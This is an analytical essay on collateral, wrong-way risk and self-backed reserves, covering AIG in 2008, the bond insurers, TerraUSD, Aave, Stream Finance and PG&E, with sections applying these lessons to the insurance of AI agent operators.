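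Securities borrowers demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. Over almost the same period, AIG's posted collateral on the CDO swaps rose by about $13 billion, from $18.9 billion to $32 billion. Securities lending therefore made up nearly two-thirds of the combined total in those weeks, although the swaps had taken more cash before then. The swaps were still the main trigger, since worries about them helped start the run on securities lending. A lawyer for the New York Fed described the combination to the Congressional Oversight Panel as a "double death spiral".

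### What weakened and what held its value

AIG posted cash as collateral, so a customer that had received $1 billion still had $1 billion when AIG was close to bankruptcy. The wrong-way risk was in the collateral AIG had not yet posted. When mortgage prices fell, AIG owed more on the swaps, and the mortgage securities it had bought with its borrowers' cash lost value. This was general wrong-way risk, because the same market affected both what AIG owed and its ability to pay.

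Rating triggers tied collateral more directly to AIG's own condition. A downgrade could force AIG to post more cash even if the CDOs' prices hadn't changed. The triggers increased only the amount AIG had to hand over in advance, not the losses it had agreed to cover. They were a sensible precaution for each buyer, but many buyers had taken the same precaution against AIG, and their calls arrived together.

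If AIG had failed on 15 September, its customers would have held $19.6 billion in cash against the $32.0 billion they had demanded. They would also have had no one to demand more collateral from if CDO prices fell further. Under this kind of contract, even a debtor that meets every collateral call has posted only enough to cover the fall in price so far, less any threshold.

Goldman had tried to fill the gap by buying protection against AIG's own default. It started with $100 million of protection on the day of its first collateral call and had about $2.7 billion by 12 September 2008. Goldman said that the protection cost more than $100 million and that the bank had no material direct exposure to AIG. Its main trading arm was about $2.5 billion short of collateral on 15 September, close to the amount of protection, but default protection pays only the part of a debt that creditors fail to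 recover. If AIG's creditors had recovered 40 cents on the dollar, $2.7 billion of protection would have paid about $1.6 billion, and only if the sellers had stayed solvent after AIG and Lehman both failed.

### Was AIG insolvent?

A company is illiquid if it owns more than it owes but can't turn enough of its assets into cash to pay its debts on time. It is insolvent if it owes more than it owns. A temporary loan can save an illiquid company, but an insolvent one needs new capital or has to leave some creditors unpaid.

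In September 2008 there was a good case that AIG was illiquid but not insolvent. Most of its cash and easily sold assets belonged to insurance subsidiaries, which regulators considered generally sound, but regulators restricted how much the parent could take from them. AIG had yet to lose anything from a default on the CDOs, and its first such loss, late in 2008, was only $15 million. According to the FCIC, staff told the Federal Reserve's policymakers that AIG had a liquidity crisis but that it was unclear whether it was also insolvent.

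Maiden Lane III provides some support for this view. By May 2010 its CDOs were worth $23.4 billion, while it owed the New York Fed about $16.6 billion including interest. This suggests that the prices of late 2008 were too low, but it doesn't show that the CDOs would have repaid in full, because Maiden Lane III had bought them for well under half their face value.

McDonald and Paulson concluded that AIG had problems with both liquidity and solvency. AIG had believed that its mortgage investments would eventually pay in full, but McDonald and Paulson found that the securities had since suffered real write-downs. They put AIG's losses at at least $21 billion on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the CDO swaps. In their view, the securities lending losses threatened the solvency of AIG's life insurers.

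New York's insurance regulator disagreed about the life insurers. One of its officials testified that those companies and the parent would have had enough assets to keep all of them solvent. The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that this assumed the parent didn't need its assets for AIG Financial Products. The regulator later said that the insurers could have managed without the parent. The parent did put $22.7 billion into its US life insurers in 2008, mostly to cover losses from securities lending.

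The form of the rescue also suggests that AIG needed capital as well as time. In November 2008 the Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred shares, and AIG used the money to repay part of the Federal Reserve's loan. Government support authorised for the company eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011). The government provided some of this support because AIG was in danger of another downgrade, so the total doesn't measure how insolvent AIG was. There is strong evidence that AIG had serious losses, but whether they exceeded everything the group owned depends heavily on which prices one uses for a market that had almost stopped trading.

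### An agent operator that promises to top up

An agent operator could make a promise like AIG's while comfortably solvent. Suppose it covers 20 customers for up to $1 million each. It posts $100,000 in collateral for each customer and promises to raise this to $500,000 if an outside assessor lowers its safety rating. It has another $5 million in cash. One customer then loses $600,000 because of an agent's mistake, and the assessor lowers the rating.

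The operator could easily pay the $600,000. But all 20 customers can now demand another $400,000 each, or $8 million in total, even though 19 of them have lost nothing. If the operator pays the calls in the order it receives them, it can meet 12 of them and have $200,000 left. If the customer with the loss is thirteenth, that customer ends up with $300,000, half of what it is owed.

New income may stop at the same time. A former AIG executive told the Congressional Oversight Panel that companies that owed AIG cash were "sitting on their hands" as the crisis peaked. An operator's customers could similarly delay paying fees until they knew whether the operator would survive.

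A contract might require more collateral even without a change in a formal rating, for example if the operator's cash falls below a certain level, its insurer cancels a policy or its token halves in price. One serious incident could cause all three. Raising the collateral in several small steps would reduce the sudden demand but would leave customers with less protection if the operator's condition worsened quickly.

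Disputes over value are also likely when an AI agent fails, though usually over the size of the loss rather than the price of a bond. A customer might put the cost of a deleted database at $500,000, counting lost business, while the operator counts only the $50,000 needed to rebuild it. If the customer publishes its calculation, others affected by the same fault may use it for their own claims, much as Société Générale used Goldman's prices. The operator also has a reason not to settle the first claim generously, because the other claimants could then demand similar terms.

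The contract could reduce these delays by naming an independent assessor, setting a deadline and requiring the operator to pay any undisputed amount immediately. AIG's side letters allowed it to pay part of a call without conceding the rest. But faster agreement would only have made AIG run short of cash sooner, which is an argument for prefunding.

A promise to top up collateral is less useful for agents than it was for AIG's customers, because an agent can cause a loss before anyone has time to ask for more. AIG's customers had a year of falling mortgage prices to warn them, and AIG handed over $22.4 billion in the almost 14 months between Goldman's first call and the Federal Reserve's loan. PocketOS's agent deleted its database in nine seconds, and Lobstar Wilde's transfer was irreversible as soon as it happened. A customer who asks for collateral after such a loss is in the same position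 as any other creditor asking for money.

AIG's experience is closer to that of an operator that weakens gradually, or whose customers can see its agents making more errors or handling larger sums. Those customers could call for collateral before a serious loss. But they would be relying on an operator that, unlike AIG, probably has no valuable insurance subsidiaries to pledge for an emergency loan and is unlikely to be considered too important to fail by any government.

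Once an agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, the amount lost is usually clear, and a policy limit can cap what the operator owes. AIG's obligations, by contrast, changed with the price of the CDOs and would have fallen if that price had recovered. An operator facing a known loss of $600,000 has less to gain from delaying payment, and its customer has a stronger case for being paid at once.

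## The bond insurers in 2008: guarantees with no collateral posted

AIG ran out of cash because its customers could demand collateral before any mortgage debt had defaulted. The bond insurers, often called monolines because regulators let them sell only one kind of insurance, had guaranteed similar debt, but most of their contracts gave customers no such right. The insurers got into trouble more slowly, as their credit ratings fell, and their customers ended up with large losses.

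### A guarantee worth the insurer's own rating

A city that sells bonds can pay a bond insurer a one-off premium. In return, the insurer promises to make the interest and principal payments on schedule if the city can't. *The State of the Bond Insurance Industry* (Buckley, 2008) gives the example of a mid-sized city rated A. Once a AAA insurer guarantees the city's bonds, they become AAA too, and the city can borrow more cheaply. If the insurer later drops to AA, so do the bonds, although they can't drop below the city's own A.

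Bond insurers had little income or capital relative to what they guaranteed. In 2006 they collected $3.2 billion in premiums and guaranteed $2.3 trillion of bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008). Assured Guaranty, which survived the crisis, had $13.3 billion to pay claims on $627.5 billion of bonds in June 2010, or about $1 for every $47. These figures come from slides attached to Cristie March's *Meeting with Assured Guaranty regarding Dodd-Frank Act Title VII Rulemaking* (2010), a US Securities and Exchange Commission memo. A Moody's analyst quoted in IFR's *Every cloud* (2007) said that with so much leverage the guarantors "can't afford to make a big mistake".

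For municipal bonds, this much capital was defensible. Cities rarely default, and when they do, the cause is often local. The insurer also pays only what falls due. If a city defaults on a $100 million bond that pays 5% interest and matures in 20 years, the insurer owes $5 million in the first year. If 1% of an insurer's municipal bonds defaulted and it eventually lost 30% on them, the loss would be 0.3% of the amount insured, about a seventh of what Assured held.

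Mortgage debt was different because a nationwide fall in house prices could damage all of it. The insurers began to guarantee pools of loans in the 1980s, and from 2004 such debt made up more than half of their new business, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2008). In *Bond insurance*, Parkinson (2008) told Congress that nine US guarantors had insured about $2.5 trillion of securities, of which about $125 billion, or 5%, were CDOs that contained subprime mortgages. Suppose an insurer had $2 billion of capital and $100 billion of guarantees, including $5 billion on such CDOs. If the CDOs lost 40%, the insurer would lose all its capital, even if every other bond it guaranteed was sound.

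The insurers had chosen the safest layers of these CDOs. Fitch, where Buckley worked, reviewed about 130 of the insured deals in late 2007. All but one had started with a AAA rating, and Fitch now judged 49 of them below investment grade.

New York law limited an insurer's exposure to any single risk to 10% of its surplus and contingency reserves, but insurers could treat CDOs from different issuers as separate risks even if the mortgages came from the same lenders in the same year. In a September 2008 letter attached to March's memo, the state's insurance department called this approach inadequate and told insurers to count the original lender and the servicer as well, and to report large exposures to debt from a single year.

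Schwarcz (2021), in *Regulating Financial Guarantors*, argues that existing research on risk-taking at financial firms doesn't fully explain why guarantors took so much risk. One plausible reason is that a guarantor receives a premium and pays nothing out at the start, so the risk seems small. Posting collateral would have made that risk more visible.

### How the downgrades spread

The ratings fell before the insurers had paid many claims. The insurers had sold most of their CDO guarantees as credit default swaps, so accounting rules required them to record a loss whenever the market value of the debt fell. MBIA lost $2.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2007 after marking down its swaps by $3.4 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Bond Insurer Takes Huge 4Q Loss*. The rating agencies also expected more defaults, so they raised the capital an insurer needed for a AAA rating.

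Fitch gave insurers that fell short four to six weeks to raise the money. This worked a little like a collateral call, except that the money would stay inside the insurer and the penalty for missing the deadline was a downgrade. MBIA raised $2.5 billion in about two months, and CIFG, a smaller insurer, received $1.5 billion (Dinallo, 2008, *Bond Insurance*). Ambac postponed its attempt until markets improved, and Fitch downgraded it. By March 2008 Ambac's shares had lost nearly 90% of their value in a year, so raising much money would have meant selling a large part of the company.

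Some insurers had paid out money shortly before they needed it. At a U.S. House hearing on 14 February 2008, a congressman pointed out that MBIA's insurance company had paid its parent $500 million in special dividends in the second quarter of 2007. During the hearing, Moody's cut the rating of FGIC, another large insurer, by six notches.

| Insurer | Guarantees in 2007 | Main downgrades |
|---|---|---|
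| MBIA | $731bn | S&P took away its AAA in June 2008 |
| Ambac | $600bn | Fitch, AAA to AA, 18 January 2008; S&P, June 2008 and again in 2009 |
| FSA | $506bn | Moody's, to Aa3 by 2009; S&P still AAA in September 2010 |
| FGIC | $349bn | Fitch, AAA to AA, 30 January 2008; Moody's, six notches, 14 February |
| Security Capital Assurance (later Syncora) | $153bn | Fitch, AAA to A, 24 January 2008 |
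| Assured Guaranty | $146bn | Moody's, to Aa3 by 2009; S&P still AAA in September 2010 |
| ACA | $69bn of structured debt | S&P, A to CCC, 19 December 2007 |

After S&P's June downgrade, the annual cost of five-year protection against a default by Ambac's insurance company rose from 9.6% to 15.9% of the insured amount, according to *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*. In 2009, S&P made a much larger cut of 11 notches after Ambac announced that it expected to lose $1.6 billion on credit derivatives in one quarter, according to GlobalCapital's *Monoline Shorters Dive In After Ambac Downgrade*.

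Each downgrade lowered the value of every guarantee the insurer had sold. A school district's bonds could lose their AAA rating because of mortgages it had nothing to do with. Some money market funds could hold only highly rated debt, so they had to sell, and the FCIC noted that the market was already unstable. Parkinson reported that auctions of short-term municipal debt had begun to fail, although the trouble had started with student loans. Cities kept paying, so holders of sound municipal bonds suffered mostly from lower prices and difficulty selling.

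A downgrade also cut the insurer's future income. Cities buy a guarantee to get a better rating, so an insurer that loses its AAA can sell few new policies. It then has to pay claims on its old policies from the money it already has, which insurers call run-off.

### What the banks lost

Banks had bought guarantees that were meant to rise in value as their CDOs fell, offsetting the loss. ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011) gives the example of a bank whose insured CDOs fall in value from $5 billion to $3 billion. The guarantee should now be worth $2 billion, but if the bank thinks the insurer's weakness has removed three-quarters of that value, it must record a loss of $1.5 billion. This is general wrong-way risk, because falling mortgage values raised what the insurers owed and weakened them at the same time.

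ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, estimated that 12 large banks recorded about $54 billion of such losses from 2007 to 2010. Bank of America and Merrill Lynch, which merged at the end of 2008, accounted for $15.5 billion, Royal Bank of Scotland for $12.0 billion, UBS for $7.8 billion and Citigroup for $7.5 billion. Merrill's share equalled more than a third of its 2006 equity. The losses were estimates of what the insurers would fail to pay, and $18 billion of them remained on the banks' books at the end of 2010. ISDA also points out that the banks would have lost more without insurance, since the insurers absorbed some of the losses.

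Many banks cancelled their guarantees in return for a partial payment.

| Insurer and customer | Amount guaranteed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ambac and Citigroup, 2008 | $1.4bn | About $850m |
| XL Capital Assurance and Merrill Lynch, July 2008 | $3.74bn | $500m |
| Several insurers and UBS, 2009 | $6.5bn | About $2.0bn |
| Syncora and 17 banks, 2008 (proposed) | $52.9bn | $820m set aside |
| ACA and 29 counterparties, August 2008 | $65bn | $209m in cash and nearly $1bn in notes |

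The Ambac payment is inferred from *Ambac clears deck of $1.4 billion CDO-squared*, which reports that Ambac had recorded a loss of about $1 billion on the deal and gained about $150 million by settling. The same article reports that Merrill accepted $500 million for its guarantees from XL Capital Assurance, part of the Syncora group, a month after valuing them at $1 billion. The Syncora figures come from PropertyCasualty360's *Syncora Says It May Not Survive, Posts $493M Loss* (2008).

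The payments are not simply recovery rates, because much of the debt that ACA and Syncora guaranteed had not defaulted. However, ISDA concluded that UBS's insured assets had become essentially worthless, so UBS recovered about 30 cents for each dollar of loss in its settlement.

In March 2010, Wisconsin's insurance regulator put Ambac's riskiest policies into a separate account and suspended payments on them. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy that November, while the insurance company stayed under the regulator's supervision. In its 2025 *Combined Response to Motions to Intervene*, Ambac was still arguing with holders of its surplus notes, which are debts that an insurer repays only after it has met its obligations to policyholders. Some of these holders described themselves as former policyholders.

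### What no collateral did for the insurers and their customers

The insurers could refuse to post collateral because their AAA ratings made customers feel safe without it. Refusing also made business sense. A managing director at Radian, one of the insurers, told GlobalCapital (*Collateral Call For Monolines Gets Louder*) that insurers were there to pay claims as they arose. If they posted collateral, they would also need cash whenever a bond's market price fell, and would have to charge more for the guarantee. The Treasurer's *Minding the gap* (2007) even said there was "no risk of a run on a monoline".

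That was largely right about cash. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion has guaranteed $20 billion of CDOs, and their price falls 20%. If its contracts require collateral to match the fall, it must post $4 billion at once and fails. If they don't, it owes nothing until the CDOs miss a payment, and if losses come to only $1 billion over ten years, it can pay everyone in full.

But if the eventual losses are $4 billion, waiting mainly changes who gets paid. The customers whose bonds default first could recover everything and leave nothing for the rest. A regulator can prevent this by suspending payments, as Wisconsin's did, but then even customers with undisputed claims have to wait. Most of the monolines' customers held no collateral, unlike AIG's customers, who had at least some cash when AIG ran into trouble.

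Many of ACA's contracts did require it to post collateral after a downgrade. When S&P cut its rating on 19 December 2007, ACA would have owed at least $1.7 billion in collateral, according to CFO magazine, but its customers waived their rights the same day because it didn't have the money. They agreed to wait five more times before settling in August 2008, according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Financial Enters Global Settlement* (2008). The settlement included a cash payment of $209 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Financial Guaranty Names New CEO, Board of Directors*. The right to call for collateral had given the customers some bargaining power, even though ACA could not post what it would have owed.

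Posting collateral to the banks would also have left less money for other policyholders and the owners of insured city bonds, because an insurer's municipal and mortgage guarantees relied on the same capital. ACA kept 726 policies, mostly on municipal debt, and Maryland's regulator judged that it had enough assets to meet them. A former chief financial officer of ACA later disputed this in The Bond Buyer's *Sour Grapes*, calling the likely loss on one bankrupt borrower "staggering" compared with what the company had left.

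Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, considered splitting troubled insurers in two so that the money cities had paid would support only municipal bonds. Warren Buffett had offered to reinsure the municipal bonds alone, and at the House hearing a congressman asked whether that offer would be unfair to banks and hedge funds that had relied on the insurers' whole business. MBIA separated its municipal business in 2009, and a group of banks sued. To protect municipal bondholders in future contracts too, New York told insurers in a September 2008 letter not to guarantee swaps that required the insurers to post collateral.

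ISDA drew the opposite lesson and argued that all sizeable financial firms should post collateral against price changes from the first day. It conceded that this might not have prevented the losses, because someone would still have owned the mortgages. I think daily collateral would have helped mainly by making the insurers sell fewer guarantees before the losses.

### Why some insurers kept paying

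Assured Guaranty and FSA had the same business model as Ambac and also relied on their ratings. They differed mainly in what they had insured, and Fitch found that both had minimal exposure to the CDOs that caused the trouble. Assured attributed its survival to underwriting standards that ruled out debt backed by the riskier middle layers of mortgage securities. FSA survived with more guarantees outstanding than FGIC, so the total amount an insurer had guaranteed was a poor guide to its safety.

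Even without those CDOs, Assured absorbed almost $300 million of pretax losses in 2008 on insured debt, including home-equity loans, its chief executive said on an earnings call (transcript from Assured Guaranty). It could absorb them because they were small compared with its resources. The two companies later combined, and by September 2010 they were the only bond insurers still actively covering new municipal bonds.

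### An insurer that covers only AI agents

A specialist AI insurer could have a purer form of the monolines' problem. Its customers may work in different industries and countries, much as the CDOs had different issuers, but still depend on the same model. If that model failed seriously, even customers with no losses would have weaker cover. If their contracts with clients require a highly rated insurer, they would all have to find a new one at once, just as other insurers were reconsidering AI risks.

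One remedy, based on New York's broader definition of a single risk, is to count exposure by model provider and model version as well as by customer. But a strict limit would greatly reduce the cover an insurer could write. With $40 million of capital, a 10% limit would allow $4 million of cover for customers of any one provider. If each of the three largest providers supplied 27% of its customers, the insurer could write only about $15 million of cover in total. It could use a looser limit by assuming that a fault would never affect all of a provider's customers, but it would have little evidence for choosing that limit.

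A specialist AI insurer would have one advantage over the bond insurers, whose guarantees lasted for decades. It can sell one-year policies and stop covering a model that looks dangerous. But it would probably have to pay much faster. A company whose agent has sent money to the wrong account needs the whole amount now, so the insurer couldn't spread the loss over 20 years of interest payments. Its customers might also have less to fall back on than the owner of an insured municipal bond, who could still expect the city to pay.

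A large insurer that also covers houses, cars and factories is less exposed. If it has $10 billion of capital and writes $200 million of AI cover, a total loss on that cover would take 2% of its capital, and it would keep receiving premiums from its other customers. New York State Executive Chamber's *Governor Paterson Announces Plan to Limit Harm to Markets From Damaging Speculation* (2008) similarly said that AIG's state-regulated insurance companies were solvent because they had to hold substantial reserves. However, the life insurers among them needed large sums from the parent that year.

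The advantage depends on the insurer knowing how much AI risk it has. If its older cyber and liability policies also cover agent failures without mentioning them, the $200 million could be a small part of its AI exposure. Diversification would then spread the losses to the homeowners and drivers it insures, who would be in a similar position to the cities whose bonds lost their AAA ratings.

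## Reserves made of the issuer's own tokens or shares: TerraUSD, Aave and PG&E

The bond insurers' guarantees weakened with the insurers' own credit, but the money behind them was mostly in outside investments. Some issuers have instead backed a promise with their own tokens or shares. TerraUSD, a stablecoin backed mostly by its issuer's own tokens, collapsed within a week in May 2022. But the California utility PG&E paid half of a settlement with wildfire victims in its own shares, which eventually sold for at least what the settlement had assumed.

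### How redemptions destroyed TerraUSD's backing

TerraUSD, or UST, was a token meant to trade at one dollar. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, explains that holders could swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, the main cryptocurrency of the same blockchain. Terraform Labs, the company that developed UST, did not promise to pay dollars for it. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a profit of two cents. The swap destroyed the UST, so the supply shrank and the price tended to return to a dollar.

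This works only while LUNA keeps its value. Suppose 400 million LUNA trade at $50, for a total value of $20 billion. Redeeming $1 billion of UST creates 20 million more LUNA. If investors still value all LUNA at $20 billion, the price drops to $47.62, and redeeming a second $1 billion creates 21 million. If the two redemptions then scare investors into valuing all 441 million LUNA at $10 billion, the price drops to about $22.70, and a third $1 billion creates 44 million. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (2023) describes the same loop, in which each redemption makes the next one create more LUNA.

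In theory, LUNA's price need not fall. Redeeming $1 billion of UST also cancels $1 billion of claims on LUNA, so the total value of LUNA could rise to $21 billion, and 420 million coins would still be worth $50 each. Liu and colleagues make this argument by comparing UST to debt that converts into shares. But they saw signs in social media discussions that many investors had valued LUNA without thinking much about how much UST was outstanding.

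By May 2022 there were 18.5 billion UST. About 12 billion were deposited in Anchor, a lending service on the same blockchain, at 19.5% interest a year. Anchor's borrowers didn't pay enough to cover this interest, so Terraform Labs and an affiliated foundation made up the difference with UST that they obtained by swapping LUNA. By April this subsidy cost $6 million a day. LUNA therefore backed UST and also funded the interest that was the main reason to hold it.

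The dates below combine Liu and colleagues' account with *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024).

| May 2022 | Events | Price of UST |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Two large holders withdraw about 400 million UST from Anchor; others follow | Slightly below $1 |
| 8 | The foundation starts to spend its reserve | $0.99 |
| 9 | LUNA's total market value falls to that of all UST | $0.75 in one account, $0.35 in the other |
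| 12 | LUNA has lost almost 99% of its value | Between $0.20 and $0.90 |
| 13 | Terra halts its blockchain for a time; the exchange Binance suspends LUNA trading | Below $0.20 |

Over the week, users swapped 7.42 billion UST for LUNA. The supply of LUNA rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell from $50 to a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Terra also had a reserve of outside assets. In January 2022 its founder, Do Kwon, announced the Luna Foundation Guard, which sold LUNA to investors and bought bitcoin. This was a sensible use of a self-issued token, because it converted LUNA into bitcoin while LUNA's price was high. On 6 May the foundation held about 80,300 bitcoin and $50 million in other stablecoins. The foundation and Terraform Labs spent nearly all of this, about $2.5 billion, buying UST and LUNA to support their prices.

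The purchases helped keep UST close to a dollar until the evening of 9 May. But the $2.5 billion reserve came to less than 14 cents per UST, and traders could see its size on the blockchain. The people who sold first received nearly full value, and the reserve was gone by the time others tried to sell. Liu and colleagues estimate that accounts with more than $10 million lost 26% on average, while those with less than $1,000 lost 76%. Bitcoin's price also fell during the collapse, so even the outside reserve carried some general wrong-way risk.

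The same design had survived the loss of its peg a year earlier, in May 2021, when only 2 to 2.5 billion UST existed. Terraform Labs did nearly all the swaps into LUNA itself and presumably kept the LUNA. According to a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a trading firm also bought UST to restore the price. Investors didn't know about this support and seem to have taken the recovery as proof that the mechanism worked.

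### Endogenous and exogenous collateral

Two years before the collapse, Klages-Mundt, Harz and colleagues (2020) described this weakness in general terms in *Stablecoins 2.0*. They call collateral exogenous if it has uses outside the system it supports and only a small part of it serves as collateral there, as with the ether that backs the stablecoin Dai. Endogenous collateral is created to be collateral and has few or no other uses. Its value depends on confidence in the system, and that confidence depends partly on the collateral's value.

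Most real assets are somewhere in between. LUNA holders could earn transaction fees and vote on changes to the blockchain, so the token had some other uses. But Liu and colleagues found that most of the demand for it was speculative, which puts it close to the endogenous end.

Endogenous collateral looks strongest when no one needs to draw on it. When LUNA peaked at $119 in April 2022, its total value was high enough relative to the amount of UST that the backing seemed more than adequate. LUNA's total value fell below the amount of UST only on 9 May, when the run was already under way.

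Own-issued collateral isn't always endogenous. If a power company backs its debts with its own shares, that collateral is own-issued, but its value comes from selling electricity. By contrast, if an AI agent operator issues a token that people need only for staking behind its agents, the token has little value once customers stop trusting the agents.

### Why market value overstates the reserve

A token's market value is its latest price times the number of tokens. That price may come from a $500 trade, while a reserve might have to sell $100 million worth. Many tokens trade in automated pools, where a program holds cash and tokens and sets the price based on how much of each it holds. In the simplest type, each trade must leave the amount of cash multiplied by the number of tokens unchanged.

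Suppose the pool starts with C dollars and T tokens, and someone sells it S more tokens for R dollars. The rule requires

(C − R) × (T + S) = C × T, which gives R = C × S / (T + S).

At the starting price, the pool's tokens are worth as much as its cash. If N is the value of the tokens for sale at that price, then

R = C × N / (C + N).

A pool with $10 million of cash therefore pays $10m × $100m / $110m, or about $9.1 million, for tokens nominally worth $100 million.

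| Nominal value of tokens sold | Cash raised | Shortfall from nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0.91m | 9% |
| $10m | $5.0m | 50% |
| $100m | $9.1m | 91% |
| $1,000m | $9.9m | 99% |

The calculation assumes that this is the only place to sell, that the pool charges no fee, and that nobody else trades, adds money to the pool or withdraws it during the sale. In practice, bargain hunters might buy the token as its price fell, and the seller could raise more by selling slowly. But other holders would also sell after a serious failure, perhaps before the reserve's owner could. If they had already sold tokens nominally worth $10 million to the pool, the pool would have $5 million of cash left, and the reserve would raise only $4.2 million.

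Pools for stablecoins use different rules that keep the price near a dollar for longer. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) shows that such a pool keeps buying a failing coin at close to full price until its other asset has almost run out. The seller gets more at the expense of the people who funded the pool, but still can't take out more cash than the pool holds.

This changes the earlier rule for the size of a reserve, V ≥ L / (1 − d), because d is no longer fixed. In the simple pool, d equals V / (C + V), so it grows with the reserve. Tokens worth $10 million can cover a $5 million loss, and tokens worth $90 million can cover a $9 million loss, but no number of tokens will raise $10 million. An underwriter that accepts a token as collateral should therefore consider both how far its price might fall and how much money is available to buy it.

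A sale of new tokens can work if the loss is small compared with what buyers will pay. After crypto prices crashed on 12 March 2020, MakerDAO, which runs the Dai stablecoin, was several million dollars short because some auctions of borrowers' ether had closed with bids of almost nothing. It created about 21,000 new MKR, its own token, and sold them for roughly $5.3 million in Dai. This added only about 2% to the supply of MKR, and ether still backed most of the Dai. The buyers were paying for a share in a business they expected to continue.

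### Aave's change from its own token to lending assets

Aave lends depositors' crypto to borrowers who pledge other crypto as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth less than the loan, the shortfall is a bad debt, which depositors bear unless something else covers it. Aave's first protection against this was the Safety Module, in which people locked up AAVE, Aave's own token, in return for rewards. Aave could take some of the locked tokens and sell them to cover a bad debt. But news of a large bad debt would probably have lowered AAVE's price before the sale, and the sale would have lowered it further.

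A system called Umbrella replaced the Safety Module in late 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Aave WETH Suppliers Urged to Withdraw After KelpDAO rsETH Exploit*. People who back loans of WETH (ether in a form that suits these programs) now put up their claims on WETH they have already lent through Aave. If Aave records a WETH deficit, it can destroy some of those claims, which reduces what it owes without requiring it to sell anything. The price of ether hardly matters either, because the deficit and the reserve rise and fall in value together. This removes most of the wrong-way risk in the old design.

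LlamaRisk's *Umbrella Coverage Principles and Slashing Logic* describes a separate pool for each asset, which can cover losses only in that asset. In December 2025 the pools included about 35,000 WETH and $93 million of the stablecoin USDC. Aave's treasury takes the first loss. In one example, a deficit of 150,000 GHO, Aave's stablecoin, costs the treasury 100,000 GHO and the stakers 50,000.

The first serious test came on 18 April 2026, when an attacker forged a message to a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH. Each rsETH, issued by a company called Kelp, is supposed to represent staked ether. The attacker pledged 89,567 of these tokens as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million in WETH and a similar token.

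Aave's service providers estimated the bad debt two days later in the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). If Kelp spread the loss across all rsETH, Aave would have $123.7 million of bad debt, including about $92 million in WETH on Ethereum, where Umbrella's WETH pool held $54 million. If Kelp left the loss with rsETH on other blockchains, the bad debt would be $230.1 million, and Umbrella would pay none of it because Umbrella covered only Aave's main Ethereum market.

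Stakers had also already given notice to withdraw 18,922 of the pool's 23,507 WETH, which they could take out after 20 days. The service providers recommended pausing the pool, which would prevent withdrawals but also stop Umbrella from using the money automatically. One staker complained in the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026) of losses from "a bridge exploit in a protocol I never interacted with". An outside asset can keep its value in a crisis, but it doesn't help claimants if its owners can withdraw it first.

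In May, Aave temporarily changed the price it used for rsETH so it could seize the attacker's collateral. Contributions to a rescue effort had passed $320 million by then, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. But Li and Xu found that the full $195.3 million deficit was still on Aave's books on 10 September 2026, so Umbrella had not absorbed any of it. Aave also appears never to have sold staked AAVE to cover a loss, so there is no evidence yet that either backstop can pay a large claim.

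Aave still relies partly on its own token. Its treasury held $181 million on 20 April, including $54 million in AAVE. The other $127 million would have barely covered the smaller estimate of the bad debt, and only 55% of the larger one. Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026) describes a proposal for the crypto project Mantle to lend Aave up to 30,000 ether, worth about $70 million. The security would have included about $11 million in AAVE and 5% of Aave's revenue. Mantle was apparently willing to accept the token after the failure, but as a small part of the security.

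### Stream Finance and circular backing

An issuer can also make its reserve look larger by pledging its own tokens to borrow money. Suppose it has $100 million in assets and customers hold 100 million of its tokens. It creates another 100 million tokens, pledges them to borrow $80 million and loses the money. If it can't repay the loan, 200 million tokens share the original $100 million, so each is worth 50 cents. The lender thought it had $100 million of collateral but has $50 million, and the customers lose half their money.

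Stream Finance, which took crypto deposits and issued a token called xUSD, seems to have done something similar. In early November 2025 it stopped withdrawals and announced that an outside manager had lost about $93 million. DL News put the loss at about 17% of the assets Stream held for customers. A 17% loss would have lowered xUSD from its usual $1.27 to about $1.05. But xUSD was trading at $0.30 when Protos' *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss, xUSD depegs 75%* appeared, and it later fell to $0.06.

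Borrowing against xUSD explains much of the difference. Rekt's *The Loop Contagion* describes how the same dollars went back and forth between Stream and Elixir, the issuer of another stablecoin, deUSD. Elixir lent against xUSD that Stream had just created, and the loans helped both companies create more tokens. When Stream failed, it owed Elixir $68 million and held most of the remaining deUSD, according to BitDegree's *Elixir Halts deUSD After Stream Finance’s $93 Million Asset Collapse*. The two reserves had looked separate but depended on each other, and Elixir ended support for deUSD after Stream's failure.

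The losses went well beyond Stream's customers. Li and Xu estimate them at $256.4 million, of which $229.3 million fell on people whose deposits had funded loans against xUSD. Many lending markets had fixed xUSD's price in their software, so they kept accepting it at full value after its market price had collapsed. But in one market, an address connected to Stream had borrowed $32 million against newly created xUSD before the price fell. A price feed that followed the market wouldn't have prevented that loan, because the market price was still too high. The lenders needed to know who had created the collateral and what assets backed it.

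Li and Xu found no compensation for these losses. Stream was still asking creditors to submit claims in 2026, according to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*.

### PG&E's shares and the Fire Victim Trust

PG&E went bankrupt after fires in northern California between 2015 and 2018 left it facing billions of dollars in claims. In July 2020 it set up the Fire Victim Trust to pay people for losses that their insurance didn't cover. It promised $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in about 477 million of its own shares, which amounted to more than a fifth of the company, according to The Sacramento Bee's *CA wildfire victims may not get full payment on PG&E claims* (2022).

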